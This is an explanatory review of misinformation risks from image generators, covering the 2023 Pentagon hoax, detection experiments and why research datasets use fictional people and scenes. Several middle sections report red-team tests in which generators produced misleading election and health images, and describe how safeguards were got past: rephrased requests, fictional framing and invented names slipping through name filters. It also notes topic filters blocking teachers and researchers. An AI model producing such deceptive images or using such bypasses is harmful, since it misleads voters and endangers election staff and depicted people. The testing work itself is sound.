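# Misinformation risk in text-to-image generation, and why research datasets use fictional people and scenes

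## Image generators, misinformation and fictional data

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. The best models now make pictures that pass for photographs, and people use them to support false claims, for instance that a government building is on fire or that the police have arrested a politician. Researchers who test whether software can detect generated images, or whether readers believe them, also need realistic pictures of people and events that look like news. But a collection of convincing pictures of real people doing things they never did would itself be dangerous if it leaked.

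Some researchers therefore invent both the people and the events, so that there is no real person's reputation to damage and no news report to contradict. The dataset's documentation may then include a statement such as "we used only fictional scenarios". What readers can conclude from that statement depends on how pictures come to mislead people, and most of that process happens after a picture is made.

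### How a text-to-image model works

Image generators learn from very large sets of captioned pictures. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan and colleagues, 2022) presented Google's Imagen, a model trained on about 860 million image-text pairs. About 460 million came from Google's internal datasets and 400 million from LAION, a public dataset of images and text from the web.

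Imagen is a diffusion model. During training, the software adds random noise to a picture, and the model estimates the clean original from the noisy version and the caption. The software then uses the size of the error to adjust the model. Imagen's training took 2.5 million rounds, each on a batch of 2,048 examples. Generation starts from pure noise. The model estimates a clean picture from the noise and the prompt, the software uses that estimate to remove a little of the noise, and the cycle repeats until a clean picture is left. Imagen first produces an image of 64 by 64 pixels, which two more diffusion models enlarge to 256 and then 1,024 pixels a side.

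A technique known as guidance strengthens the hold of the prompt on the picture. At every step the model makes two estimates of the noise, one with the prompt and one without it, and the software combines them:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = w\,\epsilon_{\text{with prompt}} + (1 - w)\,\epsilon_{\text{without prompt}}$$

If the guidance weight *w* is 1, the software uses only the estimate made with the prompt. If *w* is 3, it takes three times that estimate and subtracts twice the estimate made without the prompt, which pushes the picture away from what the model would have drawn with no instruction. The developers blanked out the captions of about a tenth of the training examples so that the model would learn to make estimates without a prompt. Saharia and colleagues found that high weights made pictures fit their prompts better but left them garish and unnatural, a fault they reduced by rescaling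 extreme pixel values at each step.

Most image generators still use diffusion, according to *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of image generation and visual evidence. However, OpenAI (2025) described image generation in its GPT-4o model as autoregressive. Instead of starting from noise, the model produces a picture piece by piece, with each piece depending on those before it, much as a language model produces text. OpenAI linked the new design to new risks, including the ability to take existing images as input and return altered ones.

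Image generators now commonly accept one or more reference images along with the prompt and carry a face, an object or a layout over into the new picture. Google's *Introducing Nano Banana Pro* gives an example prompt for a fashion picture of five people and a dog, all taken from input photos, with their identities intact. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes edits that change the setting, style or composition of an image while keeping more of its details than before. According to Wu and colleagues, Nano Banana Pro accepts up to fourteen reference images, and Qwen-Image 2.1, an Alibaba model that users can download and run outside any company's moderation, accepts up to ten. They warn that images made from the same references will agree with each other, so their agreement is weak evidence that any of them is true.

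### False claims and false captions

Misinformation means false or misleading claims, whatever the intention of those who spread them. Disinformation is misinformation spread by people who know it is false. If a propagandist writes a false post and a worried relative believes it and forwards it, only the propagandist is spreading disinformation.

A synthetic image is one made wholly or largely by a generative model. In common use, a deepfake is synthetic media that imitates a real person, although EU law defines the term more broadly. A false caption misrepresents what a real or synthetic image shows.

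A synthetic image is therefore not necessarily misinformation. A generated picture of a burning warehouse is an illustration until someone captions it with the name of a town and presents it as that morning's news. A false caption can do the same to a genuine photograph, and Wu and colleagues point out that misleading captions were a problem in photography long before image generators existed. Some pictures convey a claim without a caption because they show a famous face or contain legible text. Wu and colleagues cite Chinese press reports from April 2026 about a forged poster announcing an executive's appointment and a forged statement that a company had dissolved.

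*Typology of Risks of Generative Text-to-Image Models* (Bird, Ungless and Kasirzadeh, 2023) sorts the harms of misinformation by who suffers them. Individuals suffer when someone misuses their likeness in a smear campaign or for blackmail. Social harms include polarisation and a weaker ability to tell what is true. Harms to communities include election interference and disruption of financial markets. These distinctions matter for fictional data because misuse of a likeness requires a picture that resembles a real person, while a picture of an event can cause a market to fall even if it shows no people.

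### From a picture to a harm

A picture does harm in four steps. Someone makes it, someone attaches a claim to it, someone circulates it, and someone believes the claim or acts on it. One person can do the first three in a minute, but often different people do them, and the maker may not have intended to deceive anyone.

Wu and colleagues make a similar point by comparing an image's ordinary use with what someone later claims it is. A generated disaster scene is harmless as a hypothetical reconstruction, but the same image is dangerous when presented as a report of a real emergency. A portrait of a fictional character becomes fraudulent when an applicant submits it as proof of identity. The researchers therefore judge risk by the decision an image influences as well as by its realism, and they note that even a visibly flawed picture can cause a serious mistake if the recipient trusts the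 sender.

Inventing the people and places in a dataset changes the first step in misinformation, which is what the picture shows. The claim made about the picture, how it spreads and how viewers respond all come later, from people the dataset's creators will probably never meet.

### The Pentagon explosion that did not happen

The four steps are easy to follow in the false image that spread on 22 May 2023 of an explosion at the Pentagon, the headquarters of the US Department of Defense.

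Reporters could not establish who made the image or what tool they used. In the Associated Press fact-check *Fake Image of Pentagon Explosion Briefly Sends Jitters Through Stock Market*, Marcelo (2023) quoted Hany Farid, an image forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley. Farid pointed to flaws typical of generated images: grass that faded into concrete, an irregular fence, and a black pole that was part of both the fence and the pavement. He also noticed that the windows did not match photographs of the Pentagon.

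The claim that the picture showed the Pentagon came from the people who posted it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How a fake AI photo of a Pentagon blast went viral* (2023), it first appeared on Facebook, where a user whose account also carried material from the conspiracy group QAnon said the smoke was near the Pentagon. Michigan Public's *Fake viral images of an explosion at the Pentagon* (2023) described the image as a black cloud of smoke near a building, which the accounts posting it claimed was the Pentagon. If Farid was right about the windows, the picture did not show any particular building, and the caption supplied the location.

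The image spread mainly on Twitter. Hurst (2023) recounted in *How a fake image of a Pentagon explosion shared on Twitter* that the platform had recently begun to sell the blue check mark that used to certify an account holder's identity. An account named BloombergFeed, unconnected with Bloomberg News, carried the mark and posted the image. So did WhaleChart, a cryptocurrency account whose post, "BREAKING: Explosion near Pentagon", drew more than 500,000 views. The Russian state broadcaster RT shared the story with over three million followers, and the financial site ZeroHedge also posted it.

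The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, then fell by about 0.3 per cent just after 10 a.m. in New York, while Marcelo reported brief rises in gold and government bonds, which nervous investors often buy. According to The Star's *Fake image of a Pentagon explosion briefly goes viral* (2023), the dip lasted ten minutes. The link between the image and the dip is less certain than the headlines suggested. Snopes, a fact-checking site, wrote only that the picture "may have" caused it, and investors were also worried that morning about a possible default on US government debt.

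Even if the hoax did move the market, the picture may be only partly responsible. Adam Kobeissi, who publishes a newsletter on markets, told Marcelo that much of the trading came from programs that turn headlines into trades within milliseconds. Such programs react to words. On 23 April 2013 someone, probably a hacker, used the Associated Press's own Twitter account to report falsely that there had been an explosion at the White House and that the president was injured. *Opinion Dynamics and Price Formation* (2014) reports that the US market lost about 1 per cent, or $130 billion, within a couple of minutes and recovered about as fast. That fall was more than three times as large as the one after the picture hoax. The 2013 case shows that a text claim from a trusted account can move the market without a picture, but the comparison cannot isolate what a picture adds, because the two claims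 differed in gravity and came from sources of different standing.

The correction was quick. The Arlington County fire department and the Pentagon's police force announced that no explosion had taken place. Facebook blocked the original post behind a "false information" label, Twitter suspended BloombergFeed, and RT and ZeroHedge deleted their posts. Nick Waters of Bellingcat, a group that investigates with public sources, had already pointed out that the fence in the picture merged into the crowd barriers and that no one else had posted a photograph, a video or an eyewitness account. The lack of other reports was telling only because the caption named a real and busy place, where an explosion would have had many witnesses.

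### Four degrees of fiction

How much someone can claim with a picture depends partly on how much of it is invented. The least fictional pictures show a real, named person in a real place. Cases of this kind collected by Wu and colleagues include fabricated photographs of Donald Trump's arrest and invented group portraits linking the politician Zohran Mamdani to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Viewers can recognize the person with little help from a caption, so a made-up setting gives the subject little protection. For example, a hoax photograph of a senator in a hospital bed is about the senator, whichever hospital it shows.

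A picture of an invented person in a real place harms nobody's likeness, but it still ties an event to that place. Such pictures don't need to show people at all. In 2024, Reuters debunked generated pictures of airliners landing at a burning Beirut airport. These pictures could frighten anyone with a relative in the city. Some current generators make such settings more convincing by searching the web for reference material, which lets them put an accurate street sign or company logo into a picture of an incident that never happened.

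Invented people and places in an image are not meant to refer to anything real. An image might show, for example, a fictional speaker addressing a crowd in a fictional square. But the scene is still plausible, so a false caption can pass it off as a real event. The Pentagon image was a similar case. It showed an unidentifiable office building with smoke beside it, and one sentence of accompanying text falsely identified the building as the Pentagon.

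A visibly impossible scene is hard to pass off as real, even if someone removes or replaces its caption. For example, one of Imagen's sample pictures shows teddy bears swimming the 400-metre butterfly at the Olympics. But such images are of little use for studying how people respond to believable news pictures.

"Fictional scenarios" can describe any of these four, including the first, since the arrest in the Trump images was fictional too. A reader who sees the phrase in a paper still has to check whether the people were invented, whether the places were, and whether a stranger could tell by looking at an image that it is fictional.

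### What developers foresaw in 2022

Developers of the early photorealistic generators demonstrated them largely with impossible scenes. Imagen's main gallery includes a corgi in a house made of sushi and a panda making dough, but no people. Caution may not be the only reason, because Imagen was poor at depicting people. Saharia and colleagues showed raters a photograph and Imagen's image for the same caption, and asked which looked more real. The raters chose Imagen's image about 39 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean they could not tell the difference. The figure rose to about 44 per cent when captions that mentioned people were excluded. Google's Parti, an autoregressive model from the same year, is a clearer example of fiction used as a precaution. Its developers experimented with animals in place of human protagonists because they were concerned about the technology's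 wider effects.

Saharia and colleagues, who developed Imagen, named harassment and the spread of misinformation among the possible abuses of generative models. They released neither code nor a public demo, citing the risk of such abuses and the stereotypes and offensive material in the training data. Parti's developers thought its output was realistic enough to pass for photographs and could be used for deepfakes and disinformation. They proposed an invisible watermark in every generated image, but acknowledged that it would not undo the harm to a person whose likeness had been used without consent. They also withheld their model. Bird and colleagues later listed both Imagen and Parti as examples of limited release.

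The most specific warning came with Textual Inversion, a 2022 method that learns a new "word" for an object from a few pictures, so that users can include it in later prompts. Its developers said this kind of personalisation could help someone forge more convincing images of people who are not public figures, but they did not think their method preserved identity well enough for that to be a concern. Since then, image generators have advanced from 1,024-pixel pictures in which people were the weak point to 4K pictures that can keep five people recognisable from reference photographs. OpenAI's 2026 *ChatGPT Images 2.0* system card acknowledged that the model's greater realism could, without safeguards, allow more convincing deepfakes, including political and sexual ones.

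## How often generated images mislead, and what generators will produce

Realistic image generators make it easier to deceive people, but nobody knows how often that happens. Fact-checkers and journalists can count only the cases they notice. Wu and colleagues reviewed public reports up to October 2026 and concluded that the reports cannot be used to measure how widely people misuse current generators. Tests give firmer numbers on what generators will produce, because the testers know how many requests they made and how many misleading pictures they got back. But those pictures never reach an audience, so the tests don't measure how much harm follows.

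### Counts of generated images

Researchers from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact and the University of Westminster analysed 112 AI-generated or AI-altered items for the charity's report *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*. The items, which included videos, fabricated audio and false chatbot statements as well as images, were seen tens of millions of times by people in the UK between January 2025 and March 2026. The researchers judged that 94 (84 per cent) gave a substantively false or misleading impression and that the other 18 were only narrowly inaccurate. They also found that 46 of the 112 had substantive potential to contribute to a specific harm, such as unrest, fraud or damage to health, while the other 66 had little or none.

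Full Fact picked the items as examples of misinformation and described the collection as a snapshot, so the 84 per cent does not measure how much of all AI-generated content misleads.

Its breakdown of who might suffer is more useful for judging fictional data. Only one of the possible outcomes involved abuse of a specific individual. Eight could have hurt individuals from any group, for example through a scam or false health advice. Ten could have hurt members of a particular community, such as Muslims, Jews or the police, and 39 could have affected much or all of society, for example by provoking unrest or shifting political attitudes. These numbers depend on which items Full Fact chose, so they are not rates. But they suggest that most people at risk from AI misinformation do not appear in the images, so depicting fictional people does not protect them.

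Other recent counts are narrower. Agência Lupa, a Brazilian fact-checking agency, and the university FAAP found at least 40 AI-generated political videos and images that went viral in Brazil between February and June 2026, according to the OECD's AI incident database entry *AI-Generated Political Deepfakes Spread Misinformation Ahead of Brazil's Election* (2026). In the United States, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found more than 220 ads with AI-generated material during the 2026 election cycle. Most ran without disclosing the AI use to voters, according to Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026).

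An ad can use AI without deceiving anyone. In 2025 Andrew Cuomo, a candidate for mayor of New York, released an ad that used AI to show him operating a subway train and washing windows high above the ground. CJR's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025) described these scenes as instantly recognisable as AI to anyone who spends time online.

### Generated images compared with false captions

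None of these counts includes genuine photographs with false captions, so they cannot be used to judge which problem is bigger. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tracked false claims of all kinds about the 2026 US midterm elections. By 26 October it had recorded 432 appearances of 32 claims on 12 platforms (EconoTimes, *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards*, 2026). That total does not indicate how many of the claims relied on generated content.

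AI seems to have played a modest role in misinformation during the 2024 US presidential election. The fact-checking site PolitiFact found AI-made images and videos behind some of the election claims it examined, but noted that prominent people could easily spread a message without them. Donald Trump, for example, repeatedly said in speeches and interviews that illegal immigrants were being brought into the country to vote. That October, more than half of Americans told pollsters they were concerned about noncitizens voting. PolitiFact also cited research finding that AI-generated images spread less than traditional memes. *Don't Panic Yet*, a review from the Knight First Amendment Institute, likewise argues that people have overstated the threat of generative AI to elections.

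The 2024 evidence is a weak guide to the present because generators have since become much better at producing legible text and consistent faces. It still shows that a false claim can reach a large share of the public without a generated image.

Even a complete archive of fact-checks would not show whether generated images or falsely captioned photographs are more common. Fact-checkers usually choose claims that have already spread and that they can prove or disprove, and they see little of what people send each other privately. Suppose that equal numbers of generated images and falsely captioned photographs are circulating. If fact-checkers catch one in ten of the generated images but only one in fifty of the photographs, their archive will contain five generated images for every photograph. If those rates are reversed, false captions will appear to be five times as common.

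Nobody knows what share of generated images fact-checkers catch, and that share probably changes as the technology improves. A flawless picture may never come to a fact-checker's attention because it lacks the errors, such as a mangled hand, that make people suspicious. The number of generated images in the archive could therefore fall while the number in circulation rises. A count of fact-checks also gives the same weight to a picture seen by a hundred people as to one seen by ten million.

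### Two cases from 2026

On 30 July 2026, Google added its Nano Banana image generator to Google Earth, which displays satellite pictures of real places. Fortune (2026) reported that Google had expected people to visualise planning ideas or reconstruct historical sites. Almost immediately, users made pictures of disasters, military bases and fighting at real locations.

One early tester quoted in 404 Media's *Google Earth’s New AI Lets Anyone Fabricate Completely Bullshit Satellite Images* used typed instructions to generate images of refugees near the Mexican border, a nuclear plant in Iran and a fatal crash on an Amsterdam street. The journalist Joseph Cox generated an image of a blast crater in Los Angeles, according to Engadget's *Google rolls back the needless AI generation tools it added to Google Earth* (2026). *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky*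 (Brumfiel, 2026) illustrates the danger with an image NPR generated of fires on and near Kharg Island, the site of a strategic Iranian oil terminal.

Google withdrew the tool the day after its launch. According to Axios' *Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry* (2026), the company pointed out that generated pictures carried watermarks and did not appear in the main Google Earth view. But it acknowledged that people were sharing screenshots that seemed to break its rules. A screenshot separates the picture from the interface that identifies it as generated.

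Investigators had a particular reason to object because they use Google Earth to work out where photographs were taken and to expose false ones. A fake in the same style gains credibility by resembling their reference material. Like the fake pictures of Beirut airport, the test pictures needed a real place but no recognisable face. The press reports show what the tool could do and that users shared its output, but not how many people mistook a generated picture for a real satellite image.

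The second case involved real people's likenesses. In June 2026 Canada's Privacy Commissioner concluded that X Corp. and xAI, the companies behind the Grok chatbot, had failed to obtain valid consent to use personal information in sexualised deepfakes. Wu and colleagues report that the Commissioner cited news estimates of about 1.8 million sexualised images since 29 December 2025, and more than 6,000 an hour by 8 January, but declined to settle on an exact figure.

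Such an image can humiliate the person it depicts even if every viewer knows it is fake. Using invented people would have prevented most of that harm, as long as they did not resemble anyone real, but it would have made no difference in the Google Earth pictures.

### How well people recognise generated images

Wu and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment by Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid, the forensics specialist who later examined the Pentagon image. Participants were about as accurate at telling synthetic faces from real ones as if they had guessed, and they rated the synthetic faces as more trustworthy than the real ones. Portraits are a hard test because they have no fences, windows or crowds where a generator might make a visible mistake.

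In a 2026 experiment by Tordjman and colleagues, also described in the review, seventeen radiologists looked at two sets of X-ray images, 264 in total, half of them real. One set included images of various parts of the body made with ChatGPT-4o, and the other included chest X-rays made with a model called RoentGen. The radiologists did not know at first what the study was about, and only seven of them (41 per cent) realised without prompting that the ChatGPT images were AI-generated. After the researchers told them that some of the images were synthetic, they classified an average of 75 per cent correctly in the ChatGPT task.

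Someone scrolling through the news is more like a radiologist before the warning than after it. The exact percentages may not carry over to news photographs, since the experiment used X-rays and only seventeen people took part. But it shows that a test can overstate how many fakes people would notice in ordinary life if they know to look for them during the test.

An accuracy of 75 per cent would also lead readers to reject many real pictures if most pictures were real. Suppose 40 of every 1,000 pictures in a news feed are synthetic and a reader classifies three quarters of each type correctly. The reader will identify 30 of the 40 synthetic pictures but will also reject 240 of the 960 real ones, so eight out of nine pictures the reader calls fake will be real.

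The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, showed popular chatbots AI-generated election images and asked whether they were authentic. Most answered incorrectly, even about images they had generated themselves (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). Lawrence Norden, a Brennan Center researcher, told Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, that some chatbots linked the fakes to real events or credited them to real photographers. The chatbots failed again in a follow-up test after a California law on AI transparency took effect in August.

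### The liar's dividend

Genuine evidence is easier to deny when people know that convincing fakes exist. A politician who appears in a damaging photograph can say it was made with AI, and voters may be unable to tell whether that is true. Researchers call this advantage the liar's dividend.

The person making the excuse does not have to forge anything, as long as the public believes a forgery was possible. Every well-publicised hoax strengthens that belief, and perhaps every successful debunking does too. *Don't Panic Yet* raises a related concern, that alarmist talk about AI and elections could reduce people's trust in democracy and their satisfaction with it.

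The detection experiments make the liar's dividend plausible, since people who do little better than chance at detecting generated images cannot refute a false denial by looking at the picture. But the experiments do not show that such denials work. Voters might distrust the politician more than the photograph, or they might believe a newspaper that had a reporter at the scene. Wu and colleagues include the liar's dividend in a table of plausible harms, which they distinguish from measured rates. Researchers could test it directly by showing people a genuine, damaging picture, giving only half of them the subject's denial, and comparing how many in each group believed the picture was genuine.

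Fictional datasets offer no obvious protection against this harm. The excuse depends on what people think generators can do, and a realistic picture of an invented mayor shows their abilities just as well as a picture of a real one.

### The first election tests

In early 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse, tested whether image generators would help someone mislead voters in that year's US presidential election. It published the results in March as *Fake Image Factories*. The researchers tried 40 prompts on each of four tools: Midjourney, ChatGPT Plus, DreamStudio and Microsoft's Image Creator. In half of the 160 runs, they requested images of Joe Biden or Donald Trump in a compromising situation, such as Trump in a jail cell. In the rest, they requested scenes of election fraud or voter intimidation, such as boxes of ballots in a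 dumpster.

The researchers began each run with a plain request, then tried to get around the tool's restrictions. They recorded a failure by the tool if either approach produced a realistic and misleading image, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's full report. At least two researchers had to agree that the image looked realistic and had no obvious errors, WHDH reported. The percentages therefore measure how often a persistent user succeeded, which may be more often than a casual user would.

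The tools failed in 41 per cent of runs overall, and Midjourney, the worst of them, failed in 65 per cent. They failed in 59 per cent of runs for images about voting. Since the two halves of the test were the same size, the failure rate for images of candidates must have been about 23 per cent. All four tools were weak on voting, but only some on candidates. Website Planet reported that most of the voting images came from straightforward requests, so the researchers rarely needed to get around the tools' safeguards.

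Three of the four tools had policies against election disinformation. The gap between the two failure rates suggests that the companies put more effort into protecting the candidates than into preventing false pictures of the election.

The group tested prompts about named politicians again in June 2024, this time covering Biden, Trump and three European leaders. Midjourney failed in 40 per cent of these tests and ChatGPT in about 3 per cent, according to Dawn. Midjourney failed in half of the tests involving Biden or Trump, although activists had reported in March that it was blocking all prompts about both men. Blocking a person's name evidently did not always prevent Midjourney from generating their likeness.

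### Tests of newer generators

NewsGuard tested Google's Nano Banana Pro two weeks after the model's release in November 2025. According to *Google’s New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader* (Chomnalez and Rubinson, 2025), analysts selected 30 false claims that had circulated in October and November and that an image could plausibly support. They chose five from each of six categories: health, US politics, European politics, the Middle East, Russian influence operations and major brands. They then turned each claim into a short prompt.

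Google's image generator produced a convincing image for all 30 requests on the first attempt. The images included a Russian passport for the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, and a CNN broadcast with the false claim that vaccines cause autism. Google's policy forbade users to mislead people about elections or health, but the generator rejected none of the requests.

Thirty successes in a row leave little doubt that Nano Banana Pro had no effective filter against this sort of request at its launch, but they do not prove that the model would never refuse. Even with a random sample of claims, a true success rate of about 90 per cent would produce such a run about one time in twenty. The sample was also not random, because NewsGuard looked for claims that would suit a picture.

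In October 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University published a test in which it asked six image and video generators to show fifteen politicians, technology leaders and other public figures at a protest. As CJR reported, Grok depicted all fifteen and Meta AI refused only Taylor Swift, though neither produced an accurate likeness of Zohran Mamdani. ChatGPT's 4o generator allowed about half. OpenAI's video app, Sora, showed real people only if they had made their likenesses available to other users. Google's Gemini had been among the most restrictive tools in the test, but after an update that month it made realistic images of Biden, Trump and Elon Musk, among others.

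OpenAI chose to be permissive. Joanne Jang, who had led its work on model behaviour, wrote that employees of AI labs should not decide what people are allowed to create. Public figures had to fill out a form to opt out of appearing in ChatGPT's images. The Tow Center's test shows the results of such choices, but it measures control over people's likenesses more than misinformation, since a picture of a celebrity at a protest may do no harm.

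In spring 2026, Brennan Center researchers tested six image generators with about a hundred prompts, focusing on familiar false claims about US elections. All six made fake election material, including pictures of a person stuffing a stack of mail ballots into a drop box, a fictitious raid on a voter registration drive, and a government memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. Norden told Hendrix that every tool produced "at least a decent number" of deceptive items. That description is enough to show that none of the tools was safe, but too vague to rank them.

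The Brennan Center repeated the tests in October, weeks before the midterms. In *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, Ahmed and Doyle (2026) reported real improvement only at OpenAI. In the spring, ChatGPT had occasionally made realistic fakes in response to prompts about election fraud, but in October it consistently returned cartoons. Fictional framing had also sometimes got requests past ChatGPT's refusals in the spring, but Ahmed said OpenAI had since closed that gap.

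Two other companies' tools had become more useful to forgers. In April, Meta AI had refused to make a fake executive order restricting mail voting, but it now produced one, although some of the text was garbled. Gemini's images were more realistic than before and no longer carried a visible watermark. The remaining tools had changed little, according to EconoTimes.

### Requests that name nobody

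OpenAI's record shows that a company can block misleading images of named people but allow misleading images about elections, or do the reverse. In 2024 ChatGPT almost always refused to make misleading pictures of the leaders in the June test, but in March it had failed to prevent misleading pictures of voters and ballots. By October 2026 it was answering election fraud prompts with cartoons, but that month NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) found that OpenAI's new image generator produced false images of midterm candidates in 80 per cent of cases. These tests used different prompts and scoring, and perhaps different versions of the model, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

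A filter on names checks whether a request mentions a protected person, so it doesn't catch a request for a stranger tampering with a ballot box or a very long queue outside a polling station. OpenAI's opt-out form doesn't prevent these images either, since nobody can opt out on behalf of an invented poll worker. Such pictures harm real election staff, who may face threats from people who believe the story, and voters who stay at home because of it.

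People can also get around these protections by inventing a name. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to create seven imaginary journalists and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories under their names. Ahmed cites the case as an example of successful enforcement. It also shows that inventing people can be part of a deception, even when no real person's likeness is involved.

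Filters on topics can catch prompts that filters on names miss. Michigan Public (2024) reported that in August 2024 ChatGPT Plus refused to depict someone stuffing a ballot drop box, on the ground that the image could be taken to promote or depict election fraud. The prompt named nobody, so the subject alone must have triggered the refusal. Such a filter also blocks a teacher who wants to illustrate a lesson on election security, or a researcher who is building a set of fictional news pictures. It covers only the topics that a company has thought to include, so a rule about ballots would not have stopped the picture of smoke beside an office building that people passed off as the Pentagon.

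When ChatGPT draws a scene as a cartoon, the user gets an illustration that few viewers would mistake for a photograph. This suits a teacher, but it doesn't help a researcher who wants to know whether people or software can recognise realistic fakes.

Other tools generate a less incriminating scene than the one requested. When the Brennan Center asked Runway, an AI image and video generator, for someone tampering with mail ballots, it drew the scene with ordinary mail instead. Ahmed argues that such substitutions are a weak barrier and that refusing the request may sometimes be better. Someone could still use the unedited picture to mislead people by adding a caption claiming that the envelopes contain ballots.

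Generators sometimes add real people to a picture without being asked, which is a particular problem for anyone assembling a fictional dataset. When NewsGuard requested a broadcast on the American news channel MSNBC without naming a presenter, Nano Banana Pro drew Nicolle Wallace, a real anchor at the channel. When NewsGuard asked for a post by the chief executive of the restaurant chain Cracker Barrel, again without a name, the model added a social media handle containing the name of the real chief executive, Julie Masino. Norden said that tools in the Brennan Center's tests also inserted government seals and real officials that the researchers had not requested.

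Those prompts all referred to real organisations, which probably made the models more likely to depict real people. A prompt about an invented television channel may be less likely to produce a famous face, but the tests did not include such prompts. Researchers who write only fictional prompts therefore still have to check the generated images for real faces, names and logos.

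## Why fictional people and scenes lower the risk

Researchers invent the people and events in a dataset for four main reasons. Invention spares real people from defamation or exposure, avoids false reports about current events, and keeps ready-made false stories out of the published data. It also ensures that a model under test cannot have learned the answers in training. In ethics statements, researchers mostly discuss privacy and testing, and seldom mention misinformation.

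### Protecting real people

In *VETO*, Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues (2026) describe a way to alter a photograph slightly so that AI editing tools cannot easily reuse the person in it. They needed examples of the edits it should prevent to test it, so a third of the 300 tasks in their benchmark are defamatory edits, such as adding a suspicious object to an innocent scene or moving a person into a compromising one.

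All the people in the benchmark are synthetic, so the researchers could study defamatory edits without damaging a real person's reputation. The defamation tasks required faces distinctive enough for a judge to tell whether the edited picture showed the same person, and an invented face can meet that requirement as well as a real one. Grebe and colleagues also tried their method on forty photographs from another benchmark, but they noted that using its real identities to test defamatory edits would raise ethical concerns.

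Other researchers worry more about privacy. Dontsov, Korzh and colleagues (2024) give an unusually full rationale for using synthetic faces in *CLEAR*. This dataset tests machine unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it no longer holds particular information. It contains 3,770 captioned pictures and biographical questions about 200 invented authors. The researchers argue that synthetic faces remove the privacy risks of real ones and ensure that the dataset misrepresents nobody. They add that anyone can share such faces without the licensing restrictions on real photographs.

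*CompoSET* (2026) tests how well models match pictures with descriptions, and 32 of its 80 scenes include at least one human figure. Its section on consent states that the pictures show no real people or private spaces. *Personal Visual Memory from Explicit and Implicit Evidence* (2026) reports reducing privacy exposure by generating material for its benchmark instead of collecting users' personal data. Neither statement mentions misinformation.

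### Keeping the answers unknown

Contamination is the presence of test material in a model's earlier training data. Suppose researchers teach a model about a film star, try to make it forget her, and find that it still recognises her face. They can't tell whether the unlearning failed or the model had already learned her face from the web. If the person is invented, the researchers can train a comparison model on everything except her data and be confident that it hasn't learned about her elsewhere.

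Dontsov and colleagues made this comparison with 20 of their invented authors. A model trained on all 200 scored 0.35 on a combined measure of recall about those 20, while a model trained only on the other 180 scored 0.19. The second model presumably scored above zero because a model can guess parts of an answer. Its score is needed to estimate how much of the 0.35 came from memory.

In *PEBench*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) also wanted people and events that were not in models' training data. They placed each of 200 invented people in the same 40 event scenes, making 8,000 images in total. This let them check whether making a model unlearn a face also makes it unlearn the scene around it. They mention fake news scenes as something a model might need to unlearn, but they don't present their own invented scenes as a precaution against fake news.

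*The SMeL Test* (2025) applies the same idea to media literacy by testing whether language models ignore dubious sources. Its test documents describe plausible but fictional subjects, so that any "fact" a model repeats about them must come from those documents.

This advantage can disappear once a dataset is on the web, because later models may train on it. The SMeL Test addresses this problem with a generator that can produce a fresh test when needed. Avoiding contamination also requires only that the material be new, not that it be harmless, so a picture of an invented massacre in a real city would work as well as a picture of an invented flower show.

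### Misinformation as a stated reason

Developers of image and video datasets rarely say that they chose fictional subjects to prevent misinformation. *FilmWorld* (2026), a system that turns novels into films, is an exception. Its developers acknowledge that someone could use it to fabricate misleading footage. They describe its fictional characters and openly stylised look as "mitigations rather than guarantees" and expect caution to remain necessary as generators become more photorealistic.

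Psychologists have made the argument more directly in *Best practices for ethical conduct of misinformation research* (Greene, de Saint Laurent and colleagues, 2022), which describes fictional materials as the most obvious way around the ethical problems of exposing people to misinformation. They are mainly concerned about experiment participants. A false claim can continue to influence people after a clear correction, so a volunteer who reads a false story about a real politician may keep some of the bad impression. Using an invented politician avoids this because the story makes no false claims about a real one.

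Greene and colleagues reviewed 346 articles in which researchers exposed participants to misinformation that could affect real-world beliefs. Fewer than 30 per cent reported any debriefing, in which researchers tell participants afterwards what was false. Some researchers may have debriefed participants without reporting it, but the low figure strengthens the case for material that needs less correction.

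Researchers who worry that their datasets could spread misinformation often choose remedies other than fictional people and scenes. *SynCred-Bench* (2026) contains generated notices, screenshots, certificates and receipts. Its developers recognise that people could misuse these for fraud or misinformation, but they recommend clear labels and research-only terms. *The Coherence Trap* (2025) introduces a dataset of misleading pictures and text. To limit harm, its developers left out clearly sensitive images of contemporary conflicts, withheld their prompts, and restricted access to approved researchers. Leaving out the conflict images reduces the risk of misreporting a current event, and it doesn't require fictional events.

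### A mayor at a flood shelter

Suppose researchers want a picture of a mayor turning flood victims away from a shelter. They could show a real mayor in a real town, an invented mayor in a real town, or an invented mayor in an invented town. They could also make the scene obviously impossible, with a walrus as the mayor and the shelter on a cloud. The table shows what happens to each version at the four steps from picture to harm.

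| Version | Making the picture | Attaching a false claim | Circulating it | Believing it or acting on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real mayor, real town | No protection: it uses a real likeness | No protection: the face conveys the accusation | No protection | No protection |
| Invented mayor, real town | Blocks misuse of a likeness | Weakens the claim slightly | No protection | Weakens belief among people who know the mayor |
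| Invented mayor, invented town | Blocks misuse of a likeness and shows no real place | Weakens: someone must find a town and a flood that fit | No protection | Little protection among strangers |
| Walrus on a cloud | Shows no real person or place | Blocks nearly all claims that it is news | No protection, though people would share it as a joke | Blocks nearly all belief |

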